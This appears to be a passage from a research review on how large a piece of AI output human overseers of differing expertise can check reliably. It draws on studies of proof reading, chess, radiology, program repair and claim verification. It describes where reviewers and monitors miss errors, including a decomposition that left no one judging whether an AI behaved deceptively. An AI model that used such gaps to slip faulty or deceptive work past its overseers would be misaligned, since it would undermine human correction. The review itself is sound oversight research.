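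The mistake in that proof was in a single line, the false claim that every number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that does the same. The number 9 is a counterexample, because its only prime factor is 3. Any of the students could have confirmed this once they thought of trying 9, yet eight of the 18 accepted the proof. Seeing the line by itself might have helped them notice it, but they would still have needed the habit of testing such claims with examples.

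The eye movements also raise doubts about experts' accounts of how they work. In a 2014 survey by Mejía-Ramos and Weber, 92% of mathematicians agreed that they often skim a proof for its main ideas before reading it line by line. In the experiment, however, mathematicians first looked at the last line, on average, halfway through their reading time. Short proofs might not need skimming, but in *Watching mathematicians read mathematics*, Inglis and Alcock (2018) also found no sign of skimming when mathematicians read whole research papers. An organisation that asked experts how much of an AI's proof they need to see at once might therefore get an inaccurate answer.

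If experts check a proof mainly by connecting neighbouring lines, they may not need very large pieces to find many of its errors, but they do need to see the lines on both sides of each step. Cutting a proof into single lines would prevent them from connecting lines, which is the activity in which the mathematicians differed most from the students, so it would probably hurt experts more. Overlapping pieces, in which the last line of one is also the first line of the next, would avoid much of this loss, but would not help when a step depends on something much earlier in the proof.

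None of this is direct evidence about piece size, because everyone saw each proof whole and the experiment tests only the effect of expertise. Another gap in the evidence is that many studies measure understanding instead of error detection, and here the research on proofs does help. In *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018) asked experts and novices to read proofs either to check them or to understand them, and found that the purpose made a negligible difference to how they read. For mathematics at least, findings about how people read to understand may carry over to how they read to judge, although two people can look at the same lines in the same order and reach different verdicts.

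Inglis and Alcock suggest that proof writers could help students by stating more of the missing reasons, but that the extra detail might produce an expertise reversal effect. If readers could expand a proof where they needed to, as a later section discusses, writers would not have to choose one level of detail for everyone. Extra reasons would also make a proof longer while leaving less for the reader to work out. A generalist might then be able to judge a piece with more lines, so if an experiment measured piece size only by length, a benefit of explanation could look like a benefit of larger pieces.

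## Errors that experts miss because they read in large units

Experts can usually take in a larger piece than novices can, at least in their own field. Giving them larger pieces to judge makes sense only if they also notice the errors in them. In several experiments, experts missed things that they were well able to see. The reasons differed, and smaller pieces would help with only some of them.

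### Details that experts don't keep

In *Knowledge Structures of Computer Programmers*, Adelson (1981) concluded from two experiments that novice programmers mentally represent the details of how a program works, while experts represent what it does. After reading the hospital script, a generalist might remember a loop that calculates a correlation for each measurement and keeps the top twenty. The statistician might remember only that the script selects predictors.

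*From deep to superficial categorization with increasing expertise* (Ormerod, Fritz and Ridgway, 1999) describes a 1984 experiment in which Adelson tested whether this could put experts at a disadvantage. Expert and novice programmers saw either an abstract flowchart, which showed a program's output, or a concrete one, which showed its individual steps. They then answered an abstract or a concrete question about the code. Experts made fewer errors than novices when the flowchart and the question were both abstract or both concrete. But novices did better when a concrete question followed an abstract flowchart.

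Overseers will often be in the same position, because AI systems tend to introduce their code with a summary of what it achieves. A statistician who has just read that the script "selects predictors and tests them on separate patients" may read the code with that description in mind and check the details less carefully. The experiment also suggests a remedy that doesn't require smaller subtasks. Experts did better than novices on concrete questions after seeing the steps, so an AI could describe its steps instead of its results, or the overseer could read the code before the summary.

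Medicine has a similar finding, the intermediate effect, in which people partway through their training recall more details of a patient's case than experienced physicians do. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* explains that students don't yet recognise patterns of connected symptoms, so they work out the biological cause of each symptom separately, which takes effort and attention to detail. According to *Expertise in clinical pathology*, with practice they increasingly skip the intermediate steps and link a symptom directly to a diagnosis, a process called knowledge encapsulation. Halford and colleagues make a similar point about chunking, that a person can't inspect the relations inside a chunk without unpacking it.

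The intermediate effect is weaker evidence about oversight than Adelson's experiment, because a physician may use a blood test to reach a diagnosis and afterwards remember only the diagnosis. The effect also depends on the task. *Using cognitive theory to facilitate medical education* cites a study in which people with more medical expertise remembered laboratory results better. When the researchers announced the memory test in advance, the difference between experts and students was no longer reliable.

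For an overseer, adding a detail that isn't there could be worse than forgetting one. In *A demonstration of the costs and benefits of expertise in recognition memory*, Arkes and Freedman (1984) proposed that experts infer things they were not shown, which usually helps their memory, but that they can confuse these inferences with what they saw. Most competent prediction studies set the test patients aside first, so a statistician might falsely remember that the hospital script did too.

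Smaller pieces could help here. A statistician who receives only the ten lines that choose the measurements has less to summarise and more reason to read each line, so they might notice if the loop kept the twenty weakest correlations by mistake. They would still miss the script's actual fault because it spans two pieces.

Asking experts to explain the work might make them attend to its details without dividing it into smaller subtasks. *‘Tell me what you know’*, a 2026 study of medical students, cites earlier evidence that experienced people tend to unpack their encapsulated knowledge when they explain clinical concepts. If overseers do the same, an expert who had to say which patients each step used could check both the details and how they fit together. However, that evidence doesn't show that people find more errors in a piece of work when they explain it.

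### A familiar answer that hides a better one

Experts can also stop looking too soon because they recognise something familiar. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, gave 34 strong chess players a position with two ways to win: the smothered mate, a well-known five-move sequence that ends with the king trapped by its own pieces, and a less familiar win that took only three moves. The players were told to find the shortest win and had unlimited time.

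Players who missed the shorter win then saw almost the same position, with one bishop moved so that the smothered mate no longer worked. A separate group of 24 weaker players saw only this second version. The table gives the share who found the three-move win.

| Players | Smothered mate possible | Smothered mate blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters (6) | 100% | not needed |
| International masters (6) | 50% | 100% |
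| Masters (11) | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters (11) | 0% | 100% |
| Strong club players (8) | not tested | 63% |
| Moderately strong club players (8) | not tested | 13% |
| Average club players (8) | not tested | 0% |

So all the experts could find the shorter win, but most missed it when the familiar one was available. Bilalić and colleagues estimate that the familiar win reduced the experts' performance to that of players about three standard deviations weaker. They compared the experts' results on the first version with the weaker players' results on the second. Another experiment with four other positions gave a similar estimate.

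All the experts noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter solution. Those who failed searched for about as long as those who succeeded, typically under ten seconds. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet later recorded players' eye movements (*The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect*, 2010) and found that the first idea kept drawing players' attention to information that fitted it, even when they believed they were looking for alternatives. Telling an overseer to look again may therefore achieve less than asking a second person who hasn't heard the first one's opinion.

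Seeing the board in smaller parts would probably not have helped the chess players, and covering half of it could have hidden the shorter win. Removing the familiar answer did help, even though the board stayed the same size. An organisation could try something similar by asking overseers how they would approach a problem before showing them the AI's solution.

The players in this experiment missed a better answer, but the familiar one they gave was correct. Another of the experiments produced an error closer to a reviewer's mistake. Twelve specialists in one line of play first solved a position where a standard plan worked, then one where it failed because a bishop stood on a different square. In a third position the bishop was still on that square, but other changes, mainly to a knight's position, made the plan good again. Only four players, all grandmasters, chose it. Most of the others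 considered the plan but rejected it.

A statistician overseeing an AI might raise a false alarm by rejecting a script that uses all the patients to choose its measurements, without noticing that it later tests the model on patients from another hospital. Splitting the script into smaller pieces would make this mistake more likely, because it could separate the warning sign from the later test that makes it harmless.

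### Searching for one kind of problem

In 2013, Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search chest scans for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, report that 20 of the radiologists missed the gorilla, and that more than half of those 20 had looked straight at it. This is an example of inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something visible but unexpected while concentrating on another task.

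Radiologists who are looking for one kind of abnormality can miss another, even when it is serious. Williams, Carrigan and colleagues (2021), in *The invisible breast cancer*, had 50 radiologists mark lung nodules on a series of scans. The last scan also showed a breast mass 9.1 centimetres across, and 66% of the radiologists missed it. Those who missed it had about as many years of experience as those who saw it, and specialists in chest imaging did no better than the others.

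Williams and colleagues then showed the same scan to 30 other radiologists and asked which abnormalities on a list it contained. The list included a breast mass, and only one radiologist (3%) missed it. This second group looked at two scans instead of seven and didn't have to mark nodules, so the list may not explain the whole improvement. But Hults and colleagues describe a similar contrast in a study of 60 patients with known lesions. Neuroradiologists doing a routine reading missed lesions in 21 patients, while two radiologists looking for that type of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 patients.

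In these cases, the question the experts were asked seems to have mattered more than the amount of material they saw. Showing radiologists fewer images at a time would not have told them to look for a breast mass. Decomposition could make such misses more common, because it often gives each overseer a narrow question as well as a small piece of the work. Someone who has to check only whether a block of code runs is much like a radiologist who has to mark only nodules. A list of possible faults would help only with the faults on it. Hults and colleagues suggest another review by people with different expectations or goals, which could catch some of the faults the list leaves out.

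Experts usually do no worse than novices in this kind of experiment. Four of the 24 radiologists noticed the gorilla in the lung scans, but none of 25 people without medical training did. In a simulated traffic stop, about 58% of police trainees and 33% of experienced officers missed a gun on the dashboard.

The main exception comes from fingerprint analysis. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) asked 40 professional analysts and 40 novices to decide whether pairs of prints matched. For half of each group, the last pair contained a large gorilla made of slightly thicker ridges. Nine of the 20 novices noticed it but only two of the 20 analysts did, although the analysts spent about twice as long on the pair. The difference was statistically significant only when the count included people who first mentioned the gorilla after a follow-up question.

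Fingerprint analysts learn to ignore the thickness of a ridge because it depends on how hard the finger pressed. This habit probably helps them, since they judged 93% of the pairs correctly and the novices 69%. Ignoring a detail causes trouble only when the detail matters. A programmer who has learned to ignore variable names, for example, might overlook one that shows the AI has loaded the wrong data. Dividing the work into smaller pieces might not prevent this, because the analysts ignored thickness even when they studied each print closely.

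### How much this counts against experts

Ormerod and colleagues object that experiments such as Adelson's may show only that "experts make poor novices". In those experiments, the researchers led experts to think about a program in one way and then asked a question that suited another. Ormerod and colleagues also argue that experts can change their perspective when they need to. They asked people to sort 12 mathematics problems in as many ways as they could, and professional writers of exam questions found 4.2 ways on average, while experienced teachers found 3.5.

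The objection is a good argument against the idea that expertise is a handicap overall. In the chess experiments, the strongest players were the least affected, and the few weaker players who tried the first position also missed the shorter win. The objection is less convincing as an argument about how to assign subtasks, because an organisation can choose the size of a subtask, the summary that comes with it and the question the overseer has to answer. Those choices can create or avoid the conditions in which experts do badly.

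There is also some evidence that expertise can make people worse at judging quality. Larson and Billeter (2017), in *Adaptation and Fallibility in Experts' Judgments of Novice Performers*, found that competition judges with more expertise were more accurate about high-level competitions but less accurate about low-level ones. Judges who are used to excellent performances may find it hard to tell weak ones apart. Similarly, an expert might be good at ranking strong AI analyses and poor at ranking weak ones, whatever the size of the pieces they review.

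### Understanding a piece and checking it

There are two limits on how large a piece of work an overseer can handle. The first is the largest piece they can understand, meaning they can explain what it does and how its parts fit together. The second is the largest piece in which they reliably find errors. The theories of chunking and the memory experiments are mostly about the first limit, but an organisation that assigns work to overseers needs to know the second.

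For a novice, the two limits may be close together, because a novice has to read most of the elements one by one. For an expert they could be far apart. Suppose a statistician can explain the whole 200-line script after one reading but finds only 60% of the errors in it. In shorter pieces they read more carefully and find a larger share of the errors they could see, but some errors become cross-piece errors. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

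| How the statistician sees the script | Errors visible within a piece | Share of those found | Share of all errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One piece of 200 lines | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| Two pieces of 100 lines | 80% | 85% | 68% |
| Four pieces of 50 lines | 65% | 90% | 59% |

Here the statistician should get the script in two pieces, even though they understand all of it. If they found 75% of the errors when reading it whole, they should get it whole. A test with errors planted in pieces of different sizes would distinguish between these cases, unlike a test of how well they understand the script, which they could explain equally well in both.

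Experts' own opinions are probably a poor substitute for that test. Twelve chess experts who saw both solutions to the first position predicted that 59% of candidate masters would find the shorter win, but none did. Wiley's 1998 paper *Expertise as mental set* cites a study in which experts in physics and music understood texts from their field better than other people did, but overestimated their own understanding. A later section describes experts who missed a flaw in an AI-written notebook. If experts choose how large each piece should be, they may well choose the largest piece they can understand, which could be too large for them to check.

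## Experiments with decomposed AI output

The most direct test of subtask size would be to give people of known skill the same faulty AI output, split into pieces of different sizes, and count the errors they catch. Nobody seems to have run that test, but a few experiments are similar. The most similar one dates from 2024, used AI models that are now far behind the best ones, and measured how well people repair errors rather than whether they notice them.

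### Repairing programs that an AI wrote

In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues recruited 30 Python programmers, mainly college students, to repair programs that GPT-4 had written for competition problems. The 11 experts could solve hard problems on LeetCode, a practice website, and six of them had won medals at national or international olympiads. The 19 non-experts could solve medium problems but almost no hard ones. On each of the 30 problems used, GPT-4's program had failed at least one unit test, which compares the program's output for a given input with the correct answer.

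A language model split a program by rewriting it as a main routine and several functions, each with a name and a short description. The new version had to give the same outputs as the original on the tests, so it normally kept the same errors. Programmers could see all the functions at once, so they could work on one small piece and still compare it with the others, which people in a scheme like Ought's could not do.

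Wen and colleagues compared the original programs with versions split in three ways. The mechanical split turned every loop and "if" statement into a separate function. In the plain split, GPT-4 chose how to divide the program, with a few examples written by the researchers. For the third, which might be called the learned split, programmers first repaired programs that models had split in various ways, and wrote down what had helped or hindered them. GPT-4 then received five pairs of better and worse splits as examples, and used them to criticise, revise and rank its own splits.

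To tell better splits from worse ones, Wen and colleagues defined the assistive value of a split program as

η = ∫₀ᵀ eval(Aᵗ) dt

where Aᵗ is the program after someone has worked on it for t minutes, eval is the share of unit tests it passes, and T is the total time. The measure adds up the program's quality over the whole repair, so it rewards early progress as well as a good final result.

Suppose T is 30 minutes and a program passes 20% of its tests at the start. With split A, the programmer makes no progress for 20 minutes and then fixes everything, for an assistive value of 14 (0.2 × 20 + 1 × 10). With split B, the programmer reaches 60% after five minutes and then gets stuck, for a value of 16 (0.2 × 5 + 0.6 × 25). Split B has the higher value even though the program still fails 40% of its tests. For oversight, the number of complete repairs is probably a better measure than assistive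 value, because one remaining fault can make a program unusable.

On that measure, the learned split helped both groups. Experts fully repaired 17 of the 30 original programs (56.7%) and 27 of the split ones (90%), while non-experts went from 9 (30%) to 19 (63.3%). Both increases were statistically significant. Non-experts needed 40 minutes to get the original programs to pass 68% of their tests on average, but only 12 minutes with the learned split. That made them 3.3 times as fast, compared with 2.4 times for experts.

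The split made a large difference on problems that took non-experts more than 40 minutes and very little on those that took less than 25. This agrees with the accounting experiments, where the format mattered only when students had to consider many elements together. But part of the contrast may be an artefact. If Wen and colleagues sorted the problems by repair times for the original programs, some would count as hard only because one programmer happened to be slow, and the next programmer would probably have been quicker even without the split.

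### Which group gained more

Both groups repaired ten more programs with the learned split, so by that measure its value did not depend on expertise. But the groups started from different levels, and some other ways of comparing them do show a difference.

| Measure | Experts | Non-experts | Larger effect for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra programs repaired, out of 30 | 10 | 10 | neither |
| Increase in the number repaired | 59% | 111% | non-experts |
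| Fall in the number left unrepaired | 77% | 48% | experts |
| Odds of a full repair multiplied by | 6.9 | 4.0 | experts |
| Speed-up | 2.4 times | 3.3 times | non-experts |

The most relevant row depends on an organisation's goal. If it wants as many repaired programs as possible, it gains as much from splitting a non-expert's work as an expert's. If it can tolerate failures in at most one program in ten, only experts with split programs meet that standard, because splitting cut their failures from 13 to 3. If it pays people by the hour, the non-experts' larger speed-up may matter more.

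An interaction that disappears or reverses when the scale changes is weak evidence that the right subtask size depends on the overseer. A crossover, where experts do better with whole programs and non-experts do better with split ones, would be much stronger evidence because no change of scale could remove it. The expertise reversal effect can take that form, but here splitting the programs helped both experts and non-experts.

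The numbers are also so small that a difference of two programs would change the answer in that row. If the experts had repaired 25 split programs instead of 27, their odds of success would have risen by a factor of 3.8, slightly less than the non-experts' odds did.

Wen and colleagues emphasise that non-experts with split programs did as well as experts without them (19 repairs against 17). But splitting raised both groups' repairs by the same amount, so the experts' lead stayed at eight programs. An organisation could use splitting to get expert-level repairs from less expert people, but it would get better results by giving the split programs to experts.

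Wen and colleagues also didn't look for the best piece size for each group. They developed one way of splitting for everybody, and didn't test a range of splits, from a few large functions to many small ones, with experts and non-experts separately. The similar gains they found are compatible with both groups having the same best size, but experts might also have done even better with larger functions.

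### What makes a split useful

The smallest pieces were not the most helpful. On one of the two problem collections, the mechanical split produced 4.5 functions per program on average, compared with 3.1 for the learned split and 2.8 for the plain split. The mechanical split also had the simplest pieces by cyclomatic complexity, a standard count of the separate paths through a program. Yet it did not help people much in practice. Its functions came with written descriptions too, so the problem was probably where it cut the program rather than a lack of explanation.

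The programmers' comments support that reading. One criticised a split for following the syntax of the code instead of the logic of the problem. Useful splits put boundary conditions, the special cases at the edge of a problem, in their own functions. In one program, two such functions were side by side, and programmers quickly saw that a third condition was missing. In another, about opening and closing doors, one function handled "doors" by calling another that handled a "single door". This made it obvious that the program treated each door separately, even though the doors in the problem affected one another.

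The program in the door example ignored a relation, an error that is hard to see in any single line. Splitting the program into well-named functions exposed the error because the programmer could see the whole structure. If each function had gone to a different person, the one checking the function for a single door might have found nothing wrong.

Programmers could not tell in advance which splits would make repair easier. Wen and colleagues showed them pairs of splits, asked which would help more, and took the majority view of three people. The majority's choice matched the measured assistive value 49.5% of the time, which is about chance. Choosing the split with lower cyclomatic complexity did no better, at 48.4%.

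Cyclomatic complexity describes only the program, so its failure suggests that measuring the task is not enough to find the right size of a subtask, or at least that this measure isn't. The failure of people's guesses suggests that a piece can look manageable without being the right size. But the programmers made those guesses before doing any work. After repairing programs, they rated the learned splits as much more helpful than the others, in line with their actual results, so an overseer's opinion may be more reliable after a trial than before one.

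AI output that seems clearer can also fail to help. *Beyond the Traceback* (2026) tested AI rewrites of Python error messages with people of varying skill. One kind of rewrite was short and practical, and the other gave more explanation. Neither significantly improved how many errors people fixed, how long they took or how many attempts they needed. The longer explanations may have been least useful to the less proficient participants, who would be expected to need them most.

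The repair experiment leaves out much of an overseer's job. Every program was faulty, the programmers knew they had to debug it, and they could use unit tests to confirm that they had succeeded. An overseer usually has to decide first whether anything is wrong, often without such a quick check. The experiment therefore does not measure false alarms or overlooked errors. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test subtle, misleading errors, and that their non-experts were still much better than novice programmers.

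No one seems to have published a replication with newer models. The most relevant later evidence comes from *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025), in which programmers debugged programs with or without a language model. Novices solved clearly more problems with it, while experienced programmers solved somewhat more without it. The repair experiment showed no such crossover. But a language model can suggest fixes and explain code as well as divide it, so this result doesn't show that smaller pieces would harm experts.

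### Checking a claim one fact at a time

Splitting helped less when people had to decide whether something was true. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025), 233 crowd workers judged ten claims, each made up of three facts. One claim was that the company Orient Express took the name Belmond in 2014, that it runs luxury hotels, trains and cruises, and that it launched a luxury train with Irish Rail. Participants judged each claim from Wikipedia passages, then saw an AI's verdict and could change their answer. The researchers chose the claims so that the AI was right about seven of them.

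All four groups had the same passages. The table gives the share of correct final answers, and its last two columns are calculated from the published results for each claim.

| How participants worked | All claims | AI right (7 claims) | AI wrong (3 claims) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged the whole claim, then saw the AI's verdict | 71% | 86% | 34% |
| Judged the whole claim, then saw the AI's verdict and its answer on each fact | 67% | 86% | 24% |
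| Judged each fact, then saw the AI's verdict and its answer on each fact | 66% | 80% | 34% |
| The same, and also rated how useful each passage was | 62% | 74% | 32% |

Judging the facts separately did not improve accuracy overall. He and colleagues conclude that it can help when the AI's advice is misleading, but the evidence for this comes from only three claims. On two of them, people who judged each fact did better than people who judged the whole claim. On the third, about Belmond, they did worse, so the averages are almost identical. The benefit is clearer compared with people who judged the whole claim and then saw the AI's answer on each fact. Seeing those answers seems to have made wrong advice more convincing, and working through the facts first seems to have prevented this.

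One claim, about a Native American chief's wartime service, accounts for nearly two-thirds of the overall difference between judging whole claims and judging facts. The claim and the AI's verdict were both correct, but the passages did not settle one of the claim's three facts. About 80% of the people who judged the claim whole got it right, compared with 50% of those who judged it fact by fact. Someone reading the whole claim may let an unsupported detail pass, while someone who judges that detail separately can't avoid noticing the gap. Marking the claim down for that gap counted as a mistake in the experiment, but an organisation might want its overseers to flag such gaps in an AI's report.

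Asking people to rate the passages was meant to make them think harder about each fact, but it made their answers worse and significantly increased the mental effort they reported. Checking small pieces can therefore take more effort than checking the whole if every piece comes with several questions.

The experiment gives only indirect evidence about expertise. People who said they had more experience of checking facts were not reliably more accurate, but they were rating their general experience, not their knowledge of moths or trade treaties. He and colleagues also split the people who had worked fact by fact into two halves, based on how accurately they had judged the facts. The more accurate half got 70% of the final answers right and the other half 58%. The researchers take this as a sign that the method works for people who use the steps carefully. But 70% is no better than the average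 for everyone who judged whole claims, including careless people.

The facts in each claim were also largely independent, so there were no errors across pieces to miss. That should have favoured splitting, which makes the lack of an overall benefit more discouraging. Splitting might still help with longer material, since three short facts fit easily within working memory and left little load to reduce.

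### When no piece contains the deciding question

A split can also fail because it leaves out the question that matters. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had a model divide questions into subtasks, answer each subtask if it was highly confident in its answer, and pass the rest to people. A model then combined the answers. This helped with some kinds of question, but not with judging whether an AI was behaving deceptively. In those cases, the model split up the topic of the conversation. If the conversation was about gardening, people got subtasks about gardening, and nobody had to judge whether the AI's behaviour was suspicious.

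The same could happen with the hospital script if one person checked the correlations, another checked how the patients were divided, and a third checked the reported accuracy. Replacing the generalists with statisticians would help only if each could see enough of the script to raise the missing question themselves.

The participants were members of the public, so the experiment can't show whether experts would have noticed the omission. The improvement was largest on questions about long texts, but the model passed only 0.5% of those subtasks to people, so this result is weak evidence of how well people judge small pieces. On graduate-level science questions, the method did much worse than leaving people to answer on their own, although that comparison used only a few questions.

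### Claim sizes that suit AI verifiers

Developers also split text for AI models that check facts. Researchers can use these models, as well as human overseers, to study whether the right subtask size depends on the overseer's expertise, because they can easily give many models the same material split into pieces of different sizes.

In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) measured the size of a claim by its atomicity, the base-2 logarithm of the number of separate facts in it. A claim with one fact has atomicity 0, one with two has 1, and one with four has 2. They built claims of up to 16 facts by repeatedly joining pairs of smaller claims, then measured each verifier's confidence as the difference between the probabilities it gave to "true" and "false".

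Different verifiers were most confident at different sizes. When the verifiers could look up relevant passages, confidence peaked at one fact per piece for one general-purpose model, two for another, and four for a smaller model trained specifically to check facts. Three models are too few to conclude that the specialised model is like an expert who can take in larger pieces, and the best size for a given model also changed with the instructions and evidence it received. The results do show that a single size need not suit every judge, even when the claims are the same.

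The peaks are in the verifier's confidence, though, which can be misleading. Confidence correlated strongly with accuracy across all their tests (.88), so Lu and colleagues trained a system to keep splitting claims as long as this raised the verifier's confidence. With claims from one source, the system also improved accuracy, by 12 percentage points on average. With claims written by ChatGPT, it raised confidence but hardly improved accuracy. For four-fact claims from ChatGPT, it produced higher confidence but lower accuracy than any of four fixed ways of splitting, whichever of three sets of instructions the verifier had. Some of the fixed methods may have scored well only because they led the verifier to reject nearly everything. Still, choosing pieces by the judge's confidence can go wrong whether the judge is a model or a person.

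### When splitting helps a verifier

In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) studied why splitting claims helps some fact-checking systems and hurts others. They tried three splitting methods on short claims from Wikipedia and on longer answers from ChatGPT. The coarsest method produced about three pieces per short claim and five per long answer, while the finest produced about four per short claim and nine per long answer. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of a verifier's accuracy on supported text and its accuracy on unsupported text. Guessing would give 50%.

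| Text and verifier | Whole | Coarsest split | Middle split | Finest split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short claims, AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
| Short claims, MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 76.8% | 71.1% |
| Long answers, MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Long answers, GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 64.4% | 57.9% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting tends to help weaker verifiers and harm stronger ones. This pattern resembles the expertise reversal effect. AlignScore, which was barely better than guessing on short claims, gained slightly from the finer splits, while MiniCheck lost up to nine points on the same claims. GPT-4o-mini, the stronger of the two verifiers on long answers, lost seven points from the finest split.

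MiniCheck's results show that the same verifier can be strong on some material and weak on other material. It was strong on short claims, and splitting them made it do worse. Moderate splitting helped a little on long answers, where it was weak. Hu and colleagues also lengthened the short claims by adding the sentences that came before them. MiniCheck's accuracy on the unsplit text fell to 55.5%, and splitting then raised it by up to one point. But they kept the original labels, and some of the added sentences may have been false, which could explain part of the fall. With that reservation, the best size seems to depend on how hard the material is for the judge, as the relational answer predicts.

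To explain the pattern, Hu and colleagues describe the gain from splitting as

gain = A(k_d) × (1 − E) − A(k_o) × (1 − e_r)

Here A(k) is the verifier's accuracy on text of complexity k, k_o is the complexity of the original text, and k_d is the complexity of an average piece. e_r is the chance that bad evidence spoils a single check, and E is the total error from splitting the text and finding evidence for every piece.

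Suppose e_r is 2% and E is 10%. A weak verifier that gets 60% of whole claims and 80% of pieces right gains about 13 points from splitting (0.80 × 0.90 − 0.60 × 0.98). A strong verifier that improves only from 85% to 90% loses about 2 points (0.90 × 0.90 − 0.85 × 0.98). E and e_r are the same for both, but splitting raises the strong verifier's accuracy by only 5 points, compared with 20 for the weak one. These figures are invented, and Hu and colleagues did not measure E and e_r separately, so the formula is more useful for explaining the effect of splitting than for choosing a subtask size.

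It also predicts that there can be too many pieces. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues varied the text's length from one to nine sentences and split it into one to nine pieces. They scored the results with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false positives. For single sentences, F1 fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine pieces. For nine sentences, it rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six pieces, then fell back to 0.62 with nine.

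Splitting doesn't always hurt stronger models. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports almost no change for GPT-4 when it checked claims in parts, at two to four times the cost. But Wen and colleagues found that splitting helped GPT-4 judge programs. On one set of problems, it correctly judged 10.2% of its own original programs and 42.9% of those with the learned split. The figures for the weaker GPT-3.5 were 6.1% and 22.4%, so the stronger model gained more here.

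The most likely explanation is that fact-checking was easy for GPT-4 and competition programs were very hard. The splitting also differed, since the claims were broken up but the programs stayed whole. Another weakness of the program results is that more than 80% of GPT-4's programs for these problems were wrong, so a model that rejected every program would probably have scored far higher than either model tested. Splitting may have made the models more likely to reject programs without making them much better at telling good ones from bad ones.

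### What the models suggest about people

The results for AI verifiers apply best to human overseers when the problem is in the pieces rather than in the reader. Hu and colleagues sorted the errors that splitting introduces into four types: leaving out context, creating ambiguity, splitting too finely and changing the meaning. A piece that begins with "They" and includes no names is as hard for a person to check as for a model. When a split drops the word "because", nobody who sees only the pieces can judge whether one event caused the other. When Hu and colleagues had a model look for such errors and correct its own split, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the long answers rose from 57.9% to 67.0% with the method that splits most finely. A similar check before people receive their pieces would take little effort and would probably help experts and novices alike.

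Whether splitting helps also depends on the evidence supplied with each piece. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, divided 399 complex claims about news events into 1,169 smaller ones. Splitting clearly improved a model's F1, from 0.56 to 0.63, when each small claim came with its own evidence. Repeating all the evidence after every small claim made no reliable difference, and on another dataset it made results worse. The improvement also depended on telling the model which small claims were true. With matched evidence but without those verdicts, F1 was 0.55, slightly below the result for whole claims.

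This suggests that, for human overseers, splitting the output into small claims may not reduce the work if each claim comes with a hundred pages of evidence to search. Someone has to match the evidence to the claims, which can take as much knowledge as judging them. Akhter and colleagues also found that errors did less damage when a verifier answered "unverified" than when it gave a wrong verdict. An organisation could give overseers the same option, so that a generalist who doesn't know isn't forced to guess. Claims that are too large also carry a risk. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a model that accepted claims with several parts when it had evidence for only some of them.

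Results from models are a poor guide to how large a subtask a person should get. A model that checks each claim separately is never given the others, so it has none to forget, and it doesn't get tired or bored. A statistician who reads ten pieces in a row can connect them, but can also lose concentration by the eighth. The size at which a model does best has no known relation to the number of chunks a person can hold in working memory. Akhter and colleagues leave open whether splitting would help human fact-checkers or only add to their load.

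Models may be more useful for predicting what will help people. When Wen and colleagues asked GPT-4 which of two splits would make repair easier for a programmer, it chose correctly 66.7% of the time without examples and 78.1% of the time with examples from programmers' actual repairs. GPT-3.5 improved from 54.3% to 62.5%. Models could therefore narrow many possible splits down to a few worth testing. Wen and colleagues reported accuracy only for programmers in general, so it is unknown whether a model could predict that a split would help a novice and hinder an expert.

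## Studies comparing novices and experts as they supervise AI

People who supervise an AI agent at work usually decide for themselves which parts of its output to look at, how closely and in what order. Researchers have recently observed novices and experts doing this, which is closer to everyday oversight than the experiments in which researchers divided the output for them.

Causes are harder to identify in these studies because researchers can measure expertise but can't assign it. People who know more Python may also have more working memory or care more about getting code right. Most of the studies also rely on people's ratings of their own skill. If experts choose to split a task and also do it better, the splitting may have helped, or it may just be something experts tend to do. These studies can show how far apart novices and experts are on realistic work and what experts still miss,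 but not which subtask size is best for either group.

### Hidden defects in an agent's code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote one function per task, and participants could read it, edit it, run it on their own examples or question the agent before handing it over. Two functions were correct, two failed some automatic checks, and two passed the checks but contained a hidden defect. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

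Self-described beginners found and fixed 16.7% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. The groups had 6, 23 and 7 members, so the beginners fixed about 2 of 12 defects and the advanced programmers about 8 of 14. Skill had a correlation of .34 with success, but with only 36 people the true correlation could plausibly range from about 0 to .6. Experience with AI agents made no difference.

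The task mattered as well as the person. About 12 people faced each hidden defect.

| What the function had to do | Hidden defect | Share who fixed it | Average confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes in a room | Also merges classes when one ends just as the next begins | 8% | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Drops people from all but one of their classes | 25% | 4.08 |
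| Report each machine's status | Keeps the first reading instead of the latest | 33% | 4.00 |
| Build a waiting list | Keeps a person's first listed request instead of their earliest | 45% | 4.27 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 50% | 3.83 |
| Calculate members' bills | Ignores refunds | 75% | 4.50 |

Piece size probably doesn't explain most of this variation, because every piece was a single function. People most often missed a defect that was one wrong comparison sign. To find it, they had to think of two classes that meet exactly at the boundary. The study can't show whether some defects were hard only for beginners, because only about two beginners saw each defect.

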